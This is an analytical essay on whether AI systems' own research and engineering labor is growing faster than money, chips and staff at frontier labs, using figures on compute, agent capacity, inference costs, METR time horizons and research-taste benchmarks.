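# AI research labor as an input to AI progress, and whether it is outgrowing money and chips

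## The inputs to AI progress and how fast they have grown

AI research labor is research and engineering work on artificial intelligence (AI) that AI systems do, measured by the human work it replaces or adds. It includes writing code for experiments, running them and interpreting the results. Until a few years ago, people did nearly all AI research and engineering. AI systems now do a growing part of it at the companies that build the most capable models, chiefly OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind.

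The older account of AI progress does not include research labor done by AI systems. A company earns or raises money and uses it to rent chips and hire researchers. The researchers use some of the chips to test ideas, and the computing power, or "compute", used for this is called experiment compute. Other chips are used to train the next model, and the computation this takes is the model's training compute. Good ideas bring software progress, which means more capability from the same compute. Epoch AI (2025), a research group that keeps statistics on the industry, summarized this account by saying that AI companies improve their technology "by scaling up compute and labor inputs".

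Suppose a model's score on some capability scale rises by a fixed number of points each time the inputs double, so that C = a · ln X, where C is the score and X is the inputs. If the inputs grow by a constant factor every year, so that X = X₀ · e^(gt), the score rises in a straight line by a · g points a year. A lasting change in that slope, called a trend break, requires a change in a or g.

*AI in 2030*, an Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind, makes a similar but far more detailed forecast. It extends existing trends in compute, power and data to 2030, judges each bottleneck it identifies to be surmountable, and projects how well AI will do in software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction.

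It is reasonable to assume that the inputs grow smoothly, partly because companies commit to them years ahead. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public listed seven computing contracts worth about $630 billion. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, noted that the company cannot cancel 70% of that amount, which it must pay whether or not it uses the chips.

### Money, chips and people

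Spending has grown fastest at the AI laboratories. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Capital spending by the big cloud companies, which supply much of that compute, has grown more slowly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, it quadrupled between the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 and February 2026, which works out to roughly 1.6× a year.

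Revenue is the least smooth of these series. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, added up the revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, and found growth of 3.2× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025 and an annualized 8× in the first months of 2026. Anthropic accounted for most of the acceleration, and its growth has since cooled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which is still about 4.4× a year. Epoch AI has said the natural expectation for an industry this large is that growth falls from 3× a year to 2×, then to 50%, as the companies approach the size of the biggest firms in the world.

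The best single measure of growth in chips is the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that this total had doubled about every nine months since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 chip. The data hint at a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI attributes the doubling to factories making more chips and to each generation being much more powerful than the last.

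The leading laboratories' computing power has grown faster than the world total because they have taken a larger share of it. OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centers in 2024 and again in 2025. Allowing for more efficient hardware, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4× a year, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. The laboratories cannot outgrow the total indefinitely, because their share cannot exceed 100%.

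Training compute has the longest data record. For notable models, it has grown 4.1× a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Companies now publish less about their training runs, so the computing capacity of the largest single data center is a useful proxy for recent growth. That capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's June 2026 count.

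Headcount is harder to measure. The Information reported that Anthropic grew from 85 people at the start of 2023 to 300 late that year, while OpenAI grew from 375 to 770 over roughly the same period. Anthropic then grew from roughly 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report cited by Tetley (2026). *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* estimates that Google DeepMind grew only 1.4× a year, from a larger base. It gives two estimates for each of the other companies because market research firms count more employees than the press does. OpenAI grew 2× a year on the firms' data and 1.7× on press reports, while Anthropic grew 2.4×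 on the firms' data and 3× on press reports.

On a common yearly basis the inputs compare as follows. The staff figures for Anthropic and OpenAI are calculated from the counts above.

| Input | Growth per year | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute spending, Anthropic | 4× | to third quarter of 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Compute spending, OpenAI | 3× | estimate of November 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | 2024 to mid-2026 | Epoch AI |
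| Capacity of the largest data center | 3.3× | August 2024 to June 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Training compute of notable models | 4.1× | 2010 to 2025 | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* |
| Staff, Anthropic | 2.7× | end of 2024 to September 2026 | EconoTimes |
| Staff, OpenAI | 2.1× | late 2023 to March 2026 | The Information, Tetley |
| Staff, Google DeepMind | 1.4× | to about 2025 | *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* |

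The number of staff has grown more slowly than the other inputs, and the staff rows probably overstate the growth in research labor. Epoch AI's *AI companies* warns that nobody measures staff consistently, and that many OpenAI employees work in support roles whose counterparts at Google may not count as AI staff. Most new hires may not be researchers, either. Epoch AI reviewed the laboratories' job postings and found that the growth in open roles came largely from technical staff who help clients deploy AI.

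It is also harder to turn extra money into more employees than into more chips. Anthropic's personnel expenses were $3.15 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly six times the figure a year earlier, EconoTimes reported. Its staff took 21 months to grow by that much, so a good part of the extra money went to higher costs per employee, mostly through stock, rather than to more employees. Compute and infrastructure cost the company $8.95 billion in the same half-year, though that includes serving customers as well as research.

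### A different kind of input

Human researchers need years of training before a company can hire them, and hiring one more doesn't improve the skills of the others. A company that trains a better AI model can replace every running copy with it on the same day, and can run as many copies as its chips allow. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, describe automated researchers that work in parallel, around the clock and much faster than people, as long as there is compute to run them. They expect compute shortages and the difficulty of fitting AI into real work to dampen the effect, but they think at least some speedup is plausible.

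The quantity of AI research labor is roughly the number of chips running research agents multiplied by the useful work each chip yields. These chips are part of a company's inference compute, the chips that run finished models. Money buys the chips, but the work each one yields rises when models become more capable or need less compute to run, so the labor can grow faster than the hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* of November 2026, capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6×.

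AI research labor can improve the models that supply it, and those models then do better research. Mowshowitz, after a close reading of Anthropic's filing, concluded that "closing the loop" in this way is the company's core business plan. The older inputs lack such a loop or have only a slow one, as when money brings in more money through better products and sales.

This labor is hard to measure. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees by August 2026. An agent hour is not equivalent to an employee hour, because it may produce something nobody would have paid a person to do, and someone still has to look at the result. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents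 write. Spending is also a flawed measure. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, was doubling about every month when Epoch AI examined it in October 2026. That is far faster than any growth rate in the table, but it measures consumption, and the useful work may be growing far more slowly.

The first question is whether AI research labor, measured as useful work, is growing faster than money and chips, which have grown 3× or 4× a year at the leading laboratories. The second is whether that growth has made models improve faster than they did when only money, chips and people were growing.

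AI research labor could grow faster than human research labor for some time before total research labor noticeably speeds up. Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of human labor, which doubles every year, and one unit of AI labor, which grows tenfold every year. If the two simply add up, which is a generous assumption, total labor grows 2.1× in the first year and 2.4× in the second, hardly distinguishable from hiring alone. It then grows 3.6× in the third year and 6.4× in the fourth. Each input's growth rate stays constant, but the total speeds up because AI labor becomes most of it. An observer who correctly saw no trend break in the second year would badly underestimate later growth by extrapolating from the results so far.

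### Task speedup, researcher uplift and progress speedup

People who claim that AI is speeding up AI research tend to confuse three numbers. Task speedup is how much faster a particular task gets done with AI than without it. Researcher uplift is the factor by which a researcher's total useful output rises, as if each working hour were that many times longer. Progress speedup is how many times faster models improve overall than they did in an earlier baseline period.

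Consider a researcher who spends half of a 40-hour week writing code and the other half choosing what to test, waiting for experiments, reading results and talking to colleagues. A coding agent makes the code ten times faster to write. The 20 hours of coding shrink to 2 and the other 20 stay as they were, so the old week's work now takes 22 hours. The task speedup is 10. The researcher uplift is 40/22, or about 1.8. In general, if AI speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor s,

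uplift = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

and with f at one half the uplift can never pass 2, however fast the agent becomes.

The laboratory as a whole gains even less, because its researchers have more ideas to test on the same experiment compute, and because part of each new model's improvement comes from a bigger training run, which faster coding does not provide. Todd cites an informal survey in which Anthropic's researchers said that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the spring of 2026, made them about 4× as productive. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, put the true figure nearer 1.6×. Todd, who also distrusts such self-reports, calculates that 1.6× would speed up overall progress by about 1.2×. Anthropic estimated that even a real 4× productivity gain would speed it up by less than 2×.

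Both estimates fit a rule in which the progress speedup equals the uplift raised to the power 0.4. An uplift of 1.6 gives a speedup of 1.2, and an uplift of 4 gives 1.7. The researcher with the coding agent has an uplift of 1.8, which gives a speedup of about 1.27. A tenfold gain on half the work therefore lets the laboratory make a year's progress in about nine and a half months.

By the same rule, researchers would need an uplift of about 5.7 to double the pace of progress. If AI speeds up tasks tenfold, it would have to take over roughly 91% of their hours to provide that uplift. The exponent is fitted to two rough guesses, and there is no reason for it to hold far outside their range, but the calculation does show how much depends on the tasks that AI cannot yet do.

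The calculation assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but in practice the mix changes. Todd points out that researchers could move to projects that can use huge amounts of basic engineering, which would push the uplift above the calculated figure. They can also spend the saved hours on work that wasn't worth the time before, such as a tenth variant of a chart, in which case a large task speedup adds almost nothing to useful output.

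## How chips and software turn into research labor

A laboratory gets AI research labor by running trained models on chips, so a short calculation gives the quantity. Let N be the number of chips that run models and s the share of them that work on research. Let r be the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) that one chip handles per second, and h the number of tokens that an agent goes through to do what a skilled person does in an hour. The labor supply is then

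L = N · s · 3,600 · r / h

where L is the number of skilled people whose work the agents match at any given moment.

Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 such chips and gives a tenth of them to research agents. Each chip handles 500 tokens a second, or 1.8 million an hour, and an hour of human-equivalent work takes 180,000 tokens. One chip then does the work of ten people, and the thousand research chips do the work of 10,000. If the agents run all 168 hours of the week, they work as many hours as 42,000 people with 40-hour jobs.

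The token numbers are made up, but ten people per chip is Todd's estimate for an Nvidia H100 running models at the level of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. An H100 rented for about $2 an hour when Todd made the estimate, so the equivalent of one person's hour of work cost about 20 cents.

The estimate that a thousand chips are worth 42,000 researchers is implausible. It is unreliable because h is an average over only the tasks that agents can finish, and no number of tokens is enough for a task beyond their ability. The level of L is therefore very uncertain. Its growth is easier to estimate, because an error in h that stays the same from year to year cancels out.

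The growth factors of the terms multiply, so changes that would each be unremarkable in this industry can together produce a large increase in the labor supply. If in one year the number of chips rises 2.5×, the research share 1.2× and the speed per chip 1.5×, while the tokens needed per hour of work fall by half, the labor supply grows 2.5 × 1.2 × 1.5 × 2 = 9×.

### How much agent work the chips can run

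The number of chips and their speed are the best documented terms. In the year to mid-2026, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6× and its compute capacity grew 2.6×. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) derives the first figure by combining Epoch AI's data on all AI chips sold to date with an index of how well each type of chip runs models. The second figure measures capacity for 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision calculation commonly used to compare AI chips. Growth of 2.6× is about what would be expected from chip sales alone, since sales have grown 2.5× a year and the total stock of chips eventually grows at the same rate as sales.

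The other factor, 4.6 / 2.6 or about 1.8, comes from chips doing more agent work per unit of arithmetic capacity. An agent's session alternates between "prefill" and "decoding". In prefill, the model reads its instructions, some files and the output of its last command. The chip can process many of these tokens in parallel, so its arithmetic speed sets the pace. In decoding, the model writes its output one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the model's parameters and a stored record of the session from memory. Its arithmetic units often sit idle until the data arrives. Faster memory therefore produces more tokens from the same arithmetic capacity. So do faster links between chips, because a large model has to run across many of them. Agents work in long sessions with a lot of stored text, so they benefit more than a chatbot that answers short questions.

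*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) rates chips on memory and communication as well as arithmetic. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that the gain in inference performance from one chip to another can be much larger than raw speed suggests.

Epoch AI expects the 4.6× pace to slow. That seems right, because the extra 1.8× came largely from newer chips. Once those chips make up most of the stock, the gain fades unless the next generation improves memory by as much again. Without that gain, agent capacity would grow at about the same rate as compute, near 2.5× a year.

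The estimate also covers every AI chip in the world, and the leading laboratories use a minority of them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* lists likely users of the rest, including smaller language-model companies, services that run open-weight models, and systems for recommendations, biology and robotics. A single laboratory's agent capacity can grow faster than the world's. OpenAI's computing power grew around 4× a year, as the previous section described, and if its chips had the same 1.8× gain, its agent capacity would have grown about 7×. This figure is rough because the two growth rates cover different periods.

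Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how much labor AI chips could supply. Production of these chips depends on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor. Li and Bye used projected shipments of this memory from 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 could be made, then multiplied that number by the number of agents one such chip can run at once. Running nonstop on today's most capable models, the agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

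With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient Chinese model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, working as many hours as 8 billion full-time workers. The choice of model changes the count by a factor of 11 to 57, the same effect as two and a half to four years of growth in the world's compute. Li and Bye count only hours, and they warn that the quality of the work varies and that slow data center construction could delay the use of the chips.

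### What the same result costs

Software affects both r and h. A small model that does as well as a large one runs faster on the same chip, and a better model may reach its answer in fewer tokens. Outsiders rarely see either number, but they can see prices. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, searched for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and repeated the search for different dates over three years. The price fell about 47% a quarter, or 13× a year.

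On January 31, 2025, OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model. It could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about 0.04 cents a question. The cost fell 725-fold, or roughly 80-fold a year.

The fall is that steep because it is measured from when the score was new. On average, the price of reaching a given level falls 75× a year just after a model first reaches it, and 4.7× a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors arrive. If so, part of the early fall is a shrinking profit margin, which gives a laboratory no extra labor because it runs its own models at cost.

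In a comment on the post, Nils Lehr raised the opposite worry, that investors may have paid for some of the price cuts, since AI companies have made large losses. Another reader argued that open-ended work also needs retries, checking and a person to sign off on it, and that the cost of these probably falls far more slowly than the cost of a benchmark answer. The second objection seems more serious for research, where checking is much of the work.

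Other estimates vary widely. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also found that the price of a given level of performance fell fast. They cite an earlier Epoch AI estimate of 10× to 1,000× a year, depending on the level, and Erol (2025), who found that the cost of getting a correct answer fell 24.5× a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23× on another. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, bases the 13× figure on data since 2023. Coarser evidence suggests that rate goes back to 2021.

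Cheaper hardware accounts for some of the 13×. According to Todd, the price of compute has historically dropped about 30% a year, so each year a dollar buys about 1.4× as much. Dividing 13 by 1.4 leaves about 9× for better software, smaller models, chips better suited to inference and changes in margins.

### Three growth rates that hold different things constant

The best known estimate of AI labor as a whole is much higher than Epoch AI's 4.6×. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that total AI cognitive labor, meaning all the thinking work AI does, is growing more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labor. They put the growth of the world's research effort at less than 5% a year. Once AI's total rivals the human total, they argue, the two combined will grow much faster, enough to fit a century of technological progress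 into less than ten years.

The 500 is the ratio of AI labor's growth rate to human labor's, so calculating how fast AI labor grows requires the human rate. If human labor grows 5% a year, AI labor grows 2,500%, making it 26 times as large after a year. If human labor grows 2%, AI labor grows 1,000%, making it 11 times as large. Much of the 500 therefore comes from how slowly the world's human labor grows. In a laboratory that doubles its staff every year, AI labor growing 26× a year would be growing only 25 times as fast as human labor, and at 4.6× a year it would be growing less than four times as fast.

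Epoch AI's numbers make a yearly growth factor of 26 plausible. Compute grew 2.6×, so work per unit of compute would have to grow 10×. That is close to the 9× fall in price that remains after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. This comparison is rough, because the figures cover different periods and the 9× includes changes in profit margins.

| Estimate | Change per year | What it holds constant |
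|---|---|---|
| Capacity to run agents (Li) | 4.6× more | The model; only the chips change |
| Cost of a given benchmark score (Roodman and Bye) | 13× cheaper | The score; models, chips and sellers all change |
| AI cognitive labor (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*) | 26× more, if human labor grows 5% | Nothing; chips and software both improve |

The second row is a price, while the other two are quantities, so converting it to a quantity requires a budget. Anthropic's spending on compute grows 4× a year, so if the company bought work of a given benchmark level at market prices, it could buy 4 × 13 = 52× as much each year as the year before. Multiplying the 13 by the 4.6 instead would count the better chips twice.

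The 52× figure is arithmetically correct, but it would be a poor forecast of research labor. It describes work at a level some model has already reached, and that work becomes less valuable as the best models improve. A laboratory could cheaply run a vast number of copies of a 2024 model today, but its research would hardly speed up. Capacity, by contrast, leaves out every improvement in software, so it is too low a forecast for a laboratory that keeps its agents at one level of skill. It is too high for a laboratory that keeps moving its agents to larger models.

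### When AI labor becomes most of the total

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 units of human labor, growing 1.5× a year, and 100 units of AI labor, growing 4.6× a year, the rate at which agent capacity grew. Suppose also that a unit of AI labor can replace a unit of human labor in any task.

| Year | Human labor | AI labor | Total | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 | |
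| 1 | 1,500 | 460 | 1,960 | 1.8× |
| 2 | 2,250 | 2,116 | 4,366 | 2.2× |
| 3 | 3,375 | 9,734 | 13,109 | 3.0× |

Yearly growth in total research labor rises from 1.8× to 3× without a jump in any input. Each year's growth is the average of 1.5× and 4.6×, weighted by each kind of labor's share at the start of the year. AI labor is 9% of the total at first and 74% by year 3, so the next year's growth would be 3.8×, and growth after that would approach 4.6× without exceeding it.

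Changing the starting value of 100 shifts the timing of the acceleration but not the shape of the curve. If AI labor is worth only 10 units, the same acceleration happens about two years later, because the ratio of AI labor to human labor grows by a factor of 4.6 / 1.5, or about 3.1, each year and takes just over two years to grow tenfold.

The growth rate matters much more. If growth in agent capacity slows to 2.5× a year, the rate for chip sales, and nothing else improves, total labor grows 1.6×, 1.6× and then 1.7× in successive years, which would be hard to distinguish from a good run of hiring. At 26× a year, AI labor would match human labor within ten months. Whether this kind of model predicts an acceleration therefore depends mostly on the growth rate, which the estimates above place anywhere between these two rates.

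Treating the two kinds of labor as interchangeable is generous, since agents are far better at some research tasks than at others. A laboratory also needs more than labor to make progress, so the last column does not measure the speed of AI progress.

### What holds the supply back

New frontier models tend to need more chips. Todd noted that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview cost about 5× more, which suggests a model about five times larger. If a lab moves all its agents to a model that needs five times the chips per token, it will run slightly fewer copies even after a year in which its capacity grows 4.6×. Its labor can still grow if the new model finishes work in fewer tokens or does work the old one couldn't.

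Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models. This is partly because reasoning models tend to do better the longer they think, according to *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI. The best results can therefore keep getting more expensive to achieve while any given level of performance gets cheaper.

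Research agents also compete for chips with customers, training runs and the experiments that people design. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on September 17, 2026, covers how the company divides its compute. Anthropic estimated that in the week of July 13–20, AI-driven research and development used about 12% of its compute for AI research and development, and safety work used about 6%, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

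The 12% is a share of research compute, so the share of all Anthropic's chips must be lower. If it includes the experiments that agents launch, the share used to run the agents themselves is smaller still. The 12% is also one company's estimate for one week, and calculating a growth rate requires at least two such estimates.

Even a single value of s is enough to calculate how much the share can grow, though. A share of 12% can grow at most 8.3×, because agents would then have all the research compute. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents doubled monthly. A laboratory that started at Anthropic's 12% and matched that growth only by moving chips to agents would reach the limit in about three months. A rising share can therefore speed up the growth of AI labor only temporarily.

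Companies or governments could also cap the share on purpose. Anthropic's examples include limiting the compute available to research agents and reserving some for safety work. The company called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures, and it expects the figures to change if companies coordinate on a slower pace.

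Outsiders have to estimate how other laboratories use their compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference. Research agents don't fit neatly into these categories, because they are finished models running inference to do research.

Competition for chips depends on customer demand. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* argues that, on current trends, a compute shortage is probably near, especially for the long sessions that agents need, and that it would make the best models more expensive to use. Todd saw an early sign in the price of compute, which rose 30% in four months after years of falling. A higher price leaves the number of chips unchanged but raises what a laboratory gives up when it uses them for its own research.

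Li and Bye see a risk of a chip surplus by the end of 2027. To use even 20% of the projected compute to serve customers at current prices, companies would need to earn $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Even if revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by then. If demand falls that far short, laboratories will have cheap chips to spare for research agents, though they may also have less revenue to pay for them.

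More copies of a model also can't substitute for a better one. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the top two on its capabilities index, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*). Running a thousand more copies of the same model can help with work that splits into independent pieces, such as trying variants of an experiment. It helps much less with choosing which question to study, since the copies share the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. For a task that no current model can do, h has no finite value, and doubling the number of chips adds no labor for that task.

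## Which research tasks AI can take over

Extra chips add research labor only on tasks that AI models can finish. An AI research project has roughly six steps: choosing a question, designing an experiment, writing the code, running the job and fixing what breaks, interpreting the result, and deciding whether to include the idea in a large training run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) sorts this work into two abilities. Implementation covers writing code, debugging and running experiments. Research taste covers judging which problems are worth solving, which experiments are worth running and what to conclude from them.

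Current systems are much better at implementation than at choosing research questions, partly because a computer can check an implementation. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, needs a quick and reliable sign of success. Passing tests provides that for code, but it may take a year to find out whether a research question was a good choice.

### Writing code and running jobs

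Agents do best when they start from a working program and have a clear measure of improvement. On 100 such scientific coding tasks, agents had up to 12 hours to modify each program, and hidden tests then scored the result. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, beat the expert solution on 86 of the tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026).

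OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) how often agents complete its research tasks without human help: 79% of the time for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users. The gap probably reflects how easy the work is to check. Problems in a training run usually show up in its logs, while a mistake in serving code may appear only under heavy traffic.

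Agents also succeed less often on longer tasks. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without help 23% of the time in March and 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

Agents have also taken over much of the debugging. Several OpenAI teams stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because agents now handle most of those questions, according to Fortune (2026). But more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI examined up to the summer still needed at least one human intervention, ranging from a short hint to a rescue.

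### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, summarizes this kind of ability as a time horizon: the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then gets six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve of the form

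p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

where p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the human time and k is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is H, because p is one half when t equals H.

A ten-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take humans, and agents usually finish the tasks they complete in a fraction of that time. The 50% success rate applies to tasks of that length as a group, not to each task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

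In METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing 10× a year. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. If the pace held, the horizon would reach a working month of 160 hours about nine months after the update.

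From 2019 to 2025 the doubling time was about seven months, or 3.3× a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, had already estimated recent growth at about 10× a year. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. The November figure shows no sign of that slowdown yet.

Kinniment and colleagues also found that models usually match or beat the skilled humans METR tested on coding and optimization. In an optimization task, an agent tries to get the best score it can. One example is the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible. METR (2026) used it to evaluate Opus 5.5 before the model's release.

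These tasks are more self-contained and easier for software to score than most research. The people METR hires to do them have as little background knowledge as a new employee, so a researcher who has worked on the same code for two years would be faster. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when software scores it.

OpenAI's figures give a rough idea of how much this matters. Fitting METR's curve to the two length bands gives a horizon of a little under an hour in March and a little over two hours in October, which implies a doubling time of about five months. The October horizon is about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Each fit uses only two points, the models are not the same, and employees may give agents unusually awkward tasks, so the doubling time in particular is weak evidence. Still, the gap between the October horizon and METR's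 is too wide to dismiss, and researchers disagree about how to interpret it.

Measurement is getting harder because when a model solves nearly every task, few failures remain to show where its limit is. METR warned in May that time horizon estimates above 16 hours on its earlier task set were unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

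Longer tasks are expensive to calibrate. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the larger set it released in January, and the other 26 relied on estimates. At the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn used for expert time, one attempt at a 27-hour task costs about $3,200, and some attempts fail.

These problems affect the estimated time horizons more than their trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which could bias the trend.

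### Designing experiments and interpreting results

A time horizon reflects both coding skill and judgment. TasteVal separates them by dividing the work between two agents. The Researcher, which is the model under test, describes experiments in words and never writes experiment code. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, implements each experiment on a single H100 chip and reports the result. The Researcher then proposes the next experiment, and this repeats until 40 hours of chip time have been used or 120 hours have passed.

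The eight tasks include choosing training data, training and fine-tuning language models, and modeling human preferences. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The experts had the same Coder and budgets, but could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

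The main score is a compute multiplier. If the best expert needs 40 chip-hours to reach a result and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2, so the model's better judgment has the same effect as doubling chip speed. Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

The multiplier of the best models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has since doubled every 3.0 months. The quality of the final result, regardless of the compute used, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Models have become much quicker at reaching the experts' level, but the distance they get beyond it has grown at the old rate. The faster trend helps a laboratory with many modest questions, because each answer uses less of its experiment compute. A laboratory that needs the best possible answer to a single hard question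 depends more on the slower trend.

Jaffe and Sherburn had a model sort 540 final submissions by originality. Most were either familiar recipes with new settings or new combinations of published methods. None contained a component that did not exist in the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either. Of those, 20% were tuned recipes, 72% were combinations, and 8% modified a published component. The test cannot show whether models can invent methods, since the best people did well on it without inventing any.

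The models were weaker at interpreting results. Two runs of the same training code give slightly different scores. The strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and ignored any later improvement smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

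Models are also slowly getting better at predicting the outcomes of experiments, and accurate enough predictions would let researchers skip running them. Models have closed half the gap between a naive guess and the best prediction possible given random variation. On the current trend, they would close 90% of the gap by October 2030.

TasteVal does not test the choice of problem. It also gives the Researcher one chip, while a laboratory runs many experiments in parallel, and its scoring usually takes under ten minutes. Jaffe and Sherburn removed the scoring from four tasks to see how much it helped. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The comparison also put the model at a disadvantage, because the experts had worked with the scoring.

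Much depends on whether the fast trend carries over to real research. When Jaffe and Sherburn put that trend into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts how soon AI will automate its own development, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation.

### Choosing questions and deciding what to scale

Nobody can quickly check whether a research question was a good one, so evaluations usually compare models with experienced people. Anthropic researchers built a benchmark called TASTE (unrelated to TasteVal) from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. For each pair, the model has to pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, scored 48% with little reasoning and 60% with the most. Random guessing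 would reach 60% on 92 pairs about once in 25 tries, so this is weak evidence of skill. The benchmark also measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which project would produce better results.

Models do better once a project is under way. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, a blog post, describes a comparison Anthropic made on real research sessions. Judges preferred the next step proposed by Claude Opus 4.7 to the researcher's own in 50% of cases, and Claude Mythos's in 60%. A person had already chosen the question in those sessions, so the remaining decision was much narrower.

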